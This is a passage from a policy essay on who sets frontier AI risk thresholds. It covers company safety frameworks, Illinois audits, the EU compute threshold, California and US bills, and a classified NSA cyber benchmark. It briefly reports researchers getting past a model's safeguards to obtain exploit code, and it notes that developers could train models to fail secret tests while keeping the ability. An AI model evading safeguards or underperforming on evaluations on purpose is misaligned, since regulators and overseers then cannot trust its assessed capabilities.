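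The AI Office said at a meeting with the code's signatories on 17 July 2026 that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The German site Digital Magazin reports that the office published its account on 3 August and attached strict conditions on evidence and procedure. The site also reports that the office has not yet settled on a method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

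That gives the office grounds to challenge a company that only cites its competitors. But much depends on what "exceptional" means. Developers are nearly always in close competition, so an exception for competitive pressure could easily become the rule.

### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives a score, supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion, 780 assessments in all.

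Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
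| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The area that includes thresholds had the lowest combined score, so companies would gain least there from copying one another. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, often without saying who would decide. An attorney general would probably struggle to prove a breach of such a promise, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation under California's law remains unclear.

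The absolute scores should be read with some caution. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, also led the work behind its ideal framework, so SaferAI was partly grading companies against its own proposal. The study scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. The gap between the median and the combined best practices is more persuasive, because at least one company had already committed to each of those practices.

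The grades are also out of date. Since the study appeared, California's law has taken effect, the EU has begun enforcement, and Anthropic, the top-scoring company, has rewritten its policy. Anthropic would probably now lose marks for dropping its commitment to pause and for specifying fewer safeguards in advance. It might gain some for its new risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which also cover certain models it uses only internally.

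### Auditing a company against its own standard

Illinois is trying to solve the verification problem by requiring large developers, from 2028, to have an independent auditor examine their risks and safeguards every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general can request the report itself.

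*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two jobs for an auditor, one of which is to verify what a company says. An auditor with enough access could confirm that the company ran the tests it promised, that the results support its published summary, and that the safeguards were working before release. This would catch false statements and skipped steps, which outsiders can hardly detect now.

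The auditor's other job is to judge the company against relevant standards, which according to Brundage and colleagues include regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. Illinois law is less useful for this job. According to the summary on Mondaq, the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which cover how to carry out an audit but not how dangerous a model may be. An auditor could criticise the invented company with the 90% cut-off, but would have no legal limit to hold it to.

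When a company defines the checks on itself, they can be narrow, as Anthropic's policy shows. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its own main procedures but not whether the outcomes were safe. A separate, fuller review of the company's risk reports is required only when a report covers a very capable model and leaves out important information.

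The quality of Illinois's audits will also depend on how much access auditors get. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, still relies heavily on information from the company. The highest would let auditors rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to achieve it for frontier AI. Without a legal right of access, outsiders see only what a company chooses to show them. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then committed to embedding outside evaluators a few days later.

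Auditors may also depend on fees from the companies they audit, even if they are banned from having a financial interest in them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend that a non-profit body supervise auditors under government-approved standards. Illinois has until 2028 to settle these questions, and there are few experienced auditors.

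### Should companies keep writing the thresholds?

Much of the case for this arrangement rests on what governments don't know. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. California has responded by letting companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence, which can then inform stricter laws. Governments' lack of knowledge is a good reason to let companies propose tests and safeguards, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is a value judgement.

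Companies can also correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic's first policy called for testing every three months, but the company found that this rushed its teams and changed the interval to six months. If a legislature had written the three-month interval into law, developers might have kept rushing their tests for years. Some early company policies also worked well. Anthropic built better filters for dangerous biological content to meet its own standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

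A company can weaken a threshold as quickly as it can improve one, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it has done. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's version history did not highlight the change, although a linked document with marked edits showed it. Anthropic's stated reason, that capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, is plausible, but a company might also give that reason if the commitment had become inconvenient. California's 30-day rule now requires an explanation for changes to the legal framework, but it doesn't require that anyone find the explanation convincing.

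A company also has a stake in whether its model is judged to have crossed a threshold, because crossing it can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, and used this as a reason for loosening the policy. The same problem could equally be a reason to have somebody else make the declaration. Defenders of self-assessment can reply that a company with a reputation to protect won't cheat openly. This has some support, since Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025 when it was unsure whether they were necessary. But Anthropic could afford those safeguards, and reputation may count for less when the alternative is losing the lead to a competitor.

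Letting each company write its own thresholds also makes them hard to compare. A "high" level at one company may have no equivalent at another, so a regulator can't easily tell which of two models is more dangerous. The variety has some value while nobody knows which approach is best. Stelling and colleagues could identify the best practices only because companies had tried different approaches. A regulator could now turn some of those practices into minimum requirements, and the EU's "state of the art" principle is already a step in that direction.

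Competitive pressure is the hardest problem to solve from inside a company. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the pressure is real, and they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise to pause that it wouldn't keep. But they add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that the best solution is probably to have third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In June 2026 the company went further and called for governments to have the power to stop dangerous releases, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

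A legal minimum would leave companies free to set stricter thresholds and keep improving their tests. It would also bind every developer selling in the same market, so none could justify a weaker threshold by pointing to a competitor there. It would have less effect on developers in other countries, and a government worried about falling behind another country might be tempted to justify a weaker minimum by pointing to that country.

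## Lines set by legislatures and changed by regulators

A threshold set in a statute normally stays the same until lawmakers vote to change it. AI develops faster than most legislatures vote, so the EU's lawmakers gave the European Commission the power to change their compute threshold. California's lawmakers twice considered giving a regulator a similar power, but they kept that power themselves and asked a state department for advice. Neither threshold has changed so far.

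### How the EU's threshold works

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold that it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel.

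An annex to the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider before designating a model. These include the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the size and quality of its training data, its results on capability tests, how autonomously it can work, and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

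Designation matters because an efficient model below the threshold can develop more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The presumption applies automatically to models above the threshold, but the Commission would need evidence about a particular model to designate one below it.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. EU law confines delegated acts to the non-essential elements of a law, and this power covers only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators. So the Commission can change the thresholds, but it can't use this power to exempt developers of models above them from evaluating those models.

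Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts the act. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so a few governments couldn't block a new threshold. If neither body objects, the threshold takes effect. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

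Elected politicians therefore keep a veto without having to vote for each change. A threshold the Commission adopted in January could apply from April, or from July if Parliament or the Council wanted more time.

The Commission can change the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP more freely, which its guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Because guidelines are not binding law, the Commission can revise them without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object.

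### The update that hasn't come

In July 2025, the Commission was planning to brief member states on an update to the 10^25 threshold at a meeting on 18 September, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital rules.

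These people agreed that the number was out of date, but a fixed threshold can become either too low or too high. As developers train larger models, it covers more models that are well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. If training became twice as efficient, a capability that used to take 10^25 FLOP would take only 5 × 10^24.

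The Act's definition favours raising the threshold as models improve, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But someone worried about a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, has no reason to exempt a model just because better ones now exist. The French and German aim of lightening the burden on local firms may be legitimate, but it has nothing to do with how dangerous those firms' models are.

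By February 2026 the Commission had made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes the full list of priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models came first. The Commission had "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, but it was unclear whether it had dropped that work for the year.

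Those two choices work poorly together if the review leads to a higher threshold. Some models would no longer fall under the automatic presumption, and the Commission could then cover the dangerous ones only by designating them individually, which would require good criteria.

In April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that experts and EU governments had urged a change.

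Parliament and the Council then amended the AI Act themselves through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and gave the Commission new powers to adopt delegated acts. The recital that lists those powers does not mention the compute threshold. The amendment left the existing duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

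The amendment went through the full legislative procedure, which required approval from both Parliament and the Council, but it still moved quickly. The EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, and the finished law was in force by 27 July. Lawmakers faced a deadline because, without a change, the duties for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August, before the technical standards for meeting them were ready. They also used the amendment to ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a harm that had identifiable victims and had drawn much public attention. Lawmakers revising an old compute threshold would have no such deadline and no obvious victims to protect.

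More than 16 months after the plan to brief governments became public, the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission isn't clearly breaking the law. As LexisNexis notes, it can choose when to adopt such measures if the law sets no date, and "when necessary" gives it wide discretion.

There are also reasonable arguments for waiting. Companies were preparing for enforcement to begin in August 2026, and changing the threshold would have made that harder. Keeping a threshold that is too low also does limited harm, because crossing it triggers an evaluation and not a ban. If the Commission finds these arguments convincing, it could formally decide to keep 10^25 and explain why. Developers could then plan around the decision and critics could argue with it, neither of which is easy while a review is only on a list.

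### How California's regulators lost the power

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have given a regulator real control over the threshold. It would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and versions fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million.

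From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures by regulation and updated them every year. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation before it took effect. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

The agency could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million minimum training cost, which would have risen only with inflation. A dangerous model that cost $60 million to train would therefore have been exempt even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold. The cost test would also have become looser as computing got cheaper. If the price of an operation halved, a developer could have used twice as much compute before reaching $100 million.

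Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and set up a working group, which published a report on frontier AI policy in June 2025. SB 53 was the Legislature's attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers removed this power "to address opposition concerns", according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing. They replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

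They made other concessions, dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

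The analysis attributes the changes to the opposition in general, so it doesn't establish who objected to the attorney general's power or why. Someone who doesn't work for an AI company could object because the attorney general brings the lawsuits under SB 53, and many people would not want a prosecutor to decide whom the law covers as well. That objection supports giving the power to a different regulator, as SB 1047 had done, but lawmakers took it back instead.

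*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, enacted by the California Legislature, requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, any changes needed in how the law defines a frontier model and in which companies it treats as frontier developers or as large ones. The definition of a frontier model is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development, which, like the EU's definition, suggests a threshold that rises as the technology advances. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of the state law.

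The California Department of Technology took public comments until 1 June 2026, through a form that allowed it to publish every response with the sender's name. Its first report to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, showed nothing filed by August 2026.

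The Legislature doesn't have to act on the report, or even reply to it. Acting would probably take about a year. SB 53 was still in committee in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. On the same calendar, if lawmakers received a recommendation in January 2027, a new threshold could take effect in January 2028.

### New York and Congress

New York's arrangement is similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state's RAISE Act provides for rulemaking, but the final version, from March 2026, leaves the compute threshold to the legislature.

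One of several arrangements proposed in Congress is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. They wanted comments before formally introducing a bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft used the states' 10^26 threshold and a procedure for changing it much like California's. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2028.

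Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into separate bills. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

The rules for frontier models went into a separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unlike the June draft, it would let a regulator, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, change the compute threshold by regulation. The under secretary could also change the revenue and spending figures that determine which developers have extra duties. The under secretary would have to review all these figures at least every two years and publish a decision with reasons. A new figure could take effect no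 sooner than 180 days after its final version is published.

The under secretary could raise the figures but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". This limit has some appeal, because a small developer would know that no official could bring it under the law, and only Congress could decide to regulate more companies.

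But the one-way power doesn't suit the purpose the bill gives it. The under secretary is supposed to choose figures that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of improvements in algorithms. Those improvements are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. An under secretary who learned that developers could now build a catastrophically dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

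A threshold that was too high would do more damage under this bill than in California. The bill lets the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it is a frontier model. The secretary could not use this power against a dangerous model below the threshold, and its developer would also be exempt from the paperwork. States would have trouble filling the gap, because the bill also stops them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers in this area.

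The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill by the end of November and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a state could presumably keep or adopt a lower threshold. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

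Other federal proposals kept the decision in Congress. Under the US Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the secretary of commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes at least every two years. Under the bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. In the EU, a new threshold takes effect unless Parliament or the Council stops it. Inaction by a busy or divided legislature would therefore block most changes under the American bill but allow most under the EU's procedure.

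| Law or proposal | Who can change the compute threshold | Check on the change | When somebody must review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Parliament or Council can object | No fixed date |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Board of Frontier Models must approve | Agency updates it yearly from 2027 |
| SB 53 (in force) | State Legislature | Ordinary legislation | Department of Technology recommends yearly from 2027 |
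| Great American AI Act (draft) | Congress | Ordinary legislation | CAISI recommends yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Under secretary of commerce, upwards only | Public comment and a 180-day delay | Under secretary decides at least every two years |

In every row, the old number stays if the responsible body does nothing. Only SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act combine the power to change the number with a date for using it, and neither is law. The European Commission can change the EU's number but has no set date for doing so, while California sets a date for its Department of Technology without giving it the power to change the number.

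### Lawmakers and regulators compared

Lawmakers have the more legitimate claim to make the value judgements, but they can do so and still let someone else set the numerical threshold, provided they are clear about what it should achieve. In the FRONTIER Act, lawmakers try to be clear, but they don't specify whether missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, so the under secretary would have to decide.

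The bill leaves an even larger value judgement to private organisations. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster development of new medicines against lives put at risk, without Congress having said how much each should count. The under secretary would license the verifiers and approve their methods, which provides some public control, but voters couldn't easily tell whom to hold responsible for the result.

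How quickly rules change seems to depend less on the length of the formal procedure than on whether anybody has to decide by a particular date. Regulators have the shorter procedure. A delegated act needs three to six months once the Commission has adopted it, while the AI Act took from 2021 to 2024, partway through which lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But legislatures are sometimes quick. SB 1047 passed less than seven months after its introduction, despite ten rounds of amendments, and the EU's lawmakers rewrote large parts of the AI Act in 2026 while the Commission left the compute threshold unchanged.

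Regulators should have an advantage in staffing because they can employ specialists for years, while legislators deal with every subject at once. But regulators need funding to hire them. In October 2026, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its AI Act enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A recital in the July amendment calls on the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but funding is still decided in the ordinary budget process.

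The US draft was more concrete. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and permission to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. California gave its task to a department that already approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects. The department may do it well, but it will probably rely heavily on the comments it receives, and AI companies have the knowledge and motive to send detailed ones.

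That dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Capture can happen without bribery when officials deal with the same few companies every week, rely on them for information and hope to work for them one day, while the people a rule protects seldom attend the meetings. AI regulators are more exposed to this than most because only developers have full records of their training compute, and the companies compete with governments for the same small group of experts. The US draft would also have let CAISI collect fees from large developers and the organisations that audit them. Fees spare taxpayers the cost, but an agency that depends on them may hesitate to anger the companies that pay.

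A captured regulator might keep the threshold low rather than raise it, because the largest companies can afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals and might prefer a low threshold. There is little sign of this in SB 53. Its heaviest duties fall on the largest companies, and the higher revenue threshold spared those with revenues between $100 million and $500 million.

Elected officials also make concessions to industry, so people who fear capture may not avoid it by having lawmakers set the threshold. California's lawmakers weakened the revision power after industry opposition, and in the EU two elected governments asked for a higher threshold to help their own firms. These cases don't prove that legislatures make such concessions more often than regulators, because regulators' concessions are harder to see and may never become public. California published an analysis listing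 what had changed in SB 53 and why, while the Commission's 2026 priorities became public only because a news service saw an internal note.

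## A classified line held by a security agency

The EU's compute threshold is public, even if the Commission's plans for it are hard to follow. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, keeps the US threshold secret. The director of the NSA, the US agency for code-breaking and electronic spying, can change it without a vote, a consultation or an announcement.

### What the order requires

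The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, to build a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute. According to the text in the Federal Register, the benchmark assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It covers no other danger, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify.

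A model above the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consulting other officials. On a strict reading, that phrase might cover only the choice of threshold, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to cover individual models too. On that reading, one official both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The order sets no standard of evidence for that decision and doesn't require the director to give reasons. Developers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

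A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days of early access. The developer can also help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model next, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing. According to Breaking Defense, White House adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let developers take part without delaying releases.

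The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the Trump administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, as the law and policy site Just Security pointed out.

### What the government has published

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it.

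On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. The accompanying index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Judging by its length and title, this document probably explains how companies take part, and the test itself is probably kept elsewhere.

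Officials and companies have disclosed a few other details. In August the White House told developers that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, according to Defense One. Anyone can download and modify these models, so they cannot be withdrawn after release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a review took place. The government has not published the threshold or a list of the models above it.

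### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefence. At 5:21pm on 12 June, the company received a government order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

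Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government suspended access to a model for something its users could already do with other products.

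The Commerce Department issued the order under its power over exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department can confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a law on interim controls for emerging technology, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

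It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 counts as an export. Inside the United States, a company "exports" technology to a foreigner by releasing it to them, but a user who reads the model's answers never sees its code or weights. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of answers, which transfers some of the technology. The essay counters that the same rules don't treat sharing a finished program as a release, even though engineers can sometimes work out its source code. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

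The department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised government testers more early access, along with staff and computing power. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Other developers could not learn from his statement how to avoid the same treatment.

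### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies.

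OpenAI described this as a request and cited no legal order. It complied because it thought doing so was the quickest route to a wide release, but it objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* to the process becoming the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, and the model became public that month.

### Is the line binding in practice?

Neither case involved the order's threshold, because the benchmark wasn't due until August. The government acted against Fable 5 over a reported weakness in its safeguards, not a high score on a hacking test. The two cases show developers what the government may do to a company whose model worries it, but they don't establish that the NSA's label has any force of its own.

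The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The centre is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the law firm Ropes & Gray raised a similar concern in June, when it warned its clients that voluntary arrangements tend to become expected practice.

Later reports are consistent with this. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. An official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled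 back several models" and that the NSA sometimes slowed unreleased models. The article doesn't name the models or the legal power used, so outsiders can't check the claim or tell whether the threshold played any part.

A large American developer could lawfully decline to take part, but the risk is probably too great. It might well win a lawsuit over a later export order, because the order's legal basis looks weak, but its product could be offline until the court ruled. Developers with less to lose may still stay out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusals by major developers among the possible gaps in the scheme.

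In one respect an informal obligation is worse for developers than a formal one. A company that is refused a licence can usually ask for reasons and appeal, but one that gives in to an informal request has no decision to appeal against.

### The case for secrecy

A test of hacking ability is unusually sensitive. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. The most realistic tasks might also use unpatched flaws, and publishing those tasks would reveal the flaws to criminals.

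Secrecy also keeps developers from undermining the test. If a company knew the tasks, it could train a model to refuse or fail them without removing the underlying ability, and the score would mean little. Even honest developers can spoil a public test if its questions accidentally end up in their training data.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes the more strategic argument that early access gives the government a head start in cyberattack and cyberdefence, which it would want to keep private anyway. That gives the NSA a reason to want the models, but it is a weaker reason for the public to trust the agency's rulings, because an agency that values a model as a weapon has a stake in who else gets it and when.

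The choice of the NSA is easier to defend. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for this kind of danger, and the Commerce Department's civilian testing centre is tiny by comparison. But relying on the NSA's skills doesn't require keeping the whole process secret. The arguments about attackers and cheating apply to the tasks and methods, but hardly to a seven-page description of how companies take part.

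Keeping the threshold secret from developers may not work for long. A company that submits several versions of a model and learns which ones get the label can narrow down where the threshold is. The largest companies would learn the most, since they have the most models to submit.

### The case against it

Developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, as Ropes & Gray points out, and the public never had a chance to comment on the criteria. The right to ask about a model in development helps a little, but by then the developer may have spent a great deal on training. By contrast, a company can estimate its FLOP total before training starts.

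Mistakes are also harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Errors are likely even at a very capable agency, because a few trials can leave a model's true success rate very uncertain, as with the simulated network attack described earlier. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many trials it runs or how hard it tries to draw out a model's abilities.

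The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. The test could stay secret because these centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. They could do the work without taking money from the developers, and the government would still make the final decision. This would take extra time, and centres that depend on defence contracts might hesitate to contradict a defence agency. Even so, a second group of specialists would probably catch technical mistakes that the first missed.

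The other worry is favouritism. The framework lets the government help choose which companies get powerful models early, with no published criteria for the choice. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president granting one political party early access before an election. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened.

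The treatment of Anthropic is more ambiguous. The company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, so some people suspected a grudge. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the government was worried about this whole class of model. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its launch. The timing might explain the difference, since Fable 5 was already public when officials received the Amazon report. Published criteria would have let Anthropic argue that it was being treated unfairly, or let the government prove that the treatment was fair.

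### A public trigger with a secret test

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, proposes a compromise in which the government would publish the trigger for a review but keep the test classified. Export rules have long worked this way, with public thresholds for encryption key length and computer hardware performance. A manufacturer could look up whether the rules covered its product, while the government's methods of assessing it stayed secret.

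Different parts of the process carry different risks, which is a good reason to separate them:

| Part of the process | Danger in publishing it | Benefit of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and attack methods | High: attackers could copy them and developers could train for them | Outside scientists could find mistakes |
| Cut-off score | Moderate: a developer could aim just below it | Developers could predict the label |
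| Trigger for a review | Low | Developers could plan before training |
| Number, length and outcome of reviews | Low | Congress and customers could see how the government uses its power |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Low | Companies left out could object |

The comparison with encryption is only partly helpful. A manufacturer knows exactly how long its keys are, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys a code-breaker would have to try. No single number predicts a model's hacking ability nearly as well as key length predicts the difficulty of breaking encryption. Training compute is the closest equivalent, but De Mooy accepts that a developer can stay just under a compute limit and that cheap additional training can change what a model can do. Hardware limits are a closer match, partly because officials had to keep raising them as computers improved.

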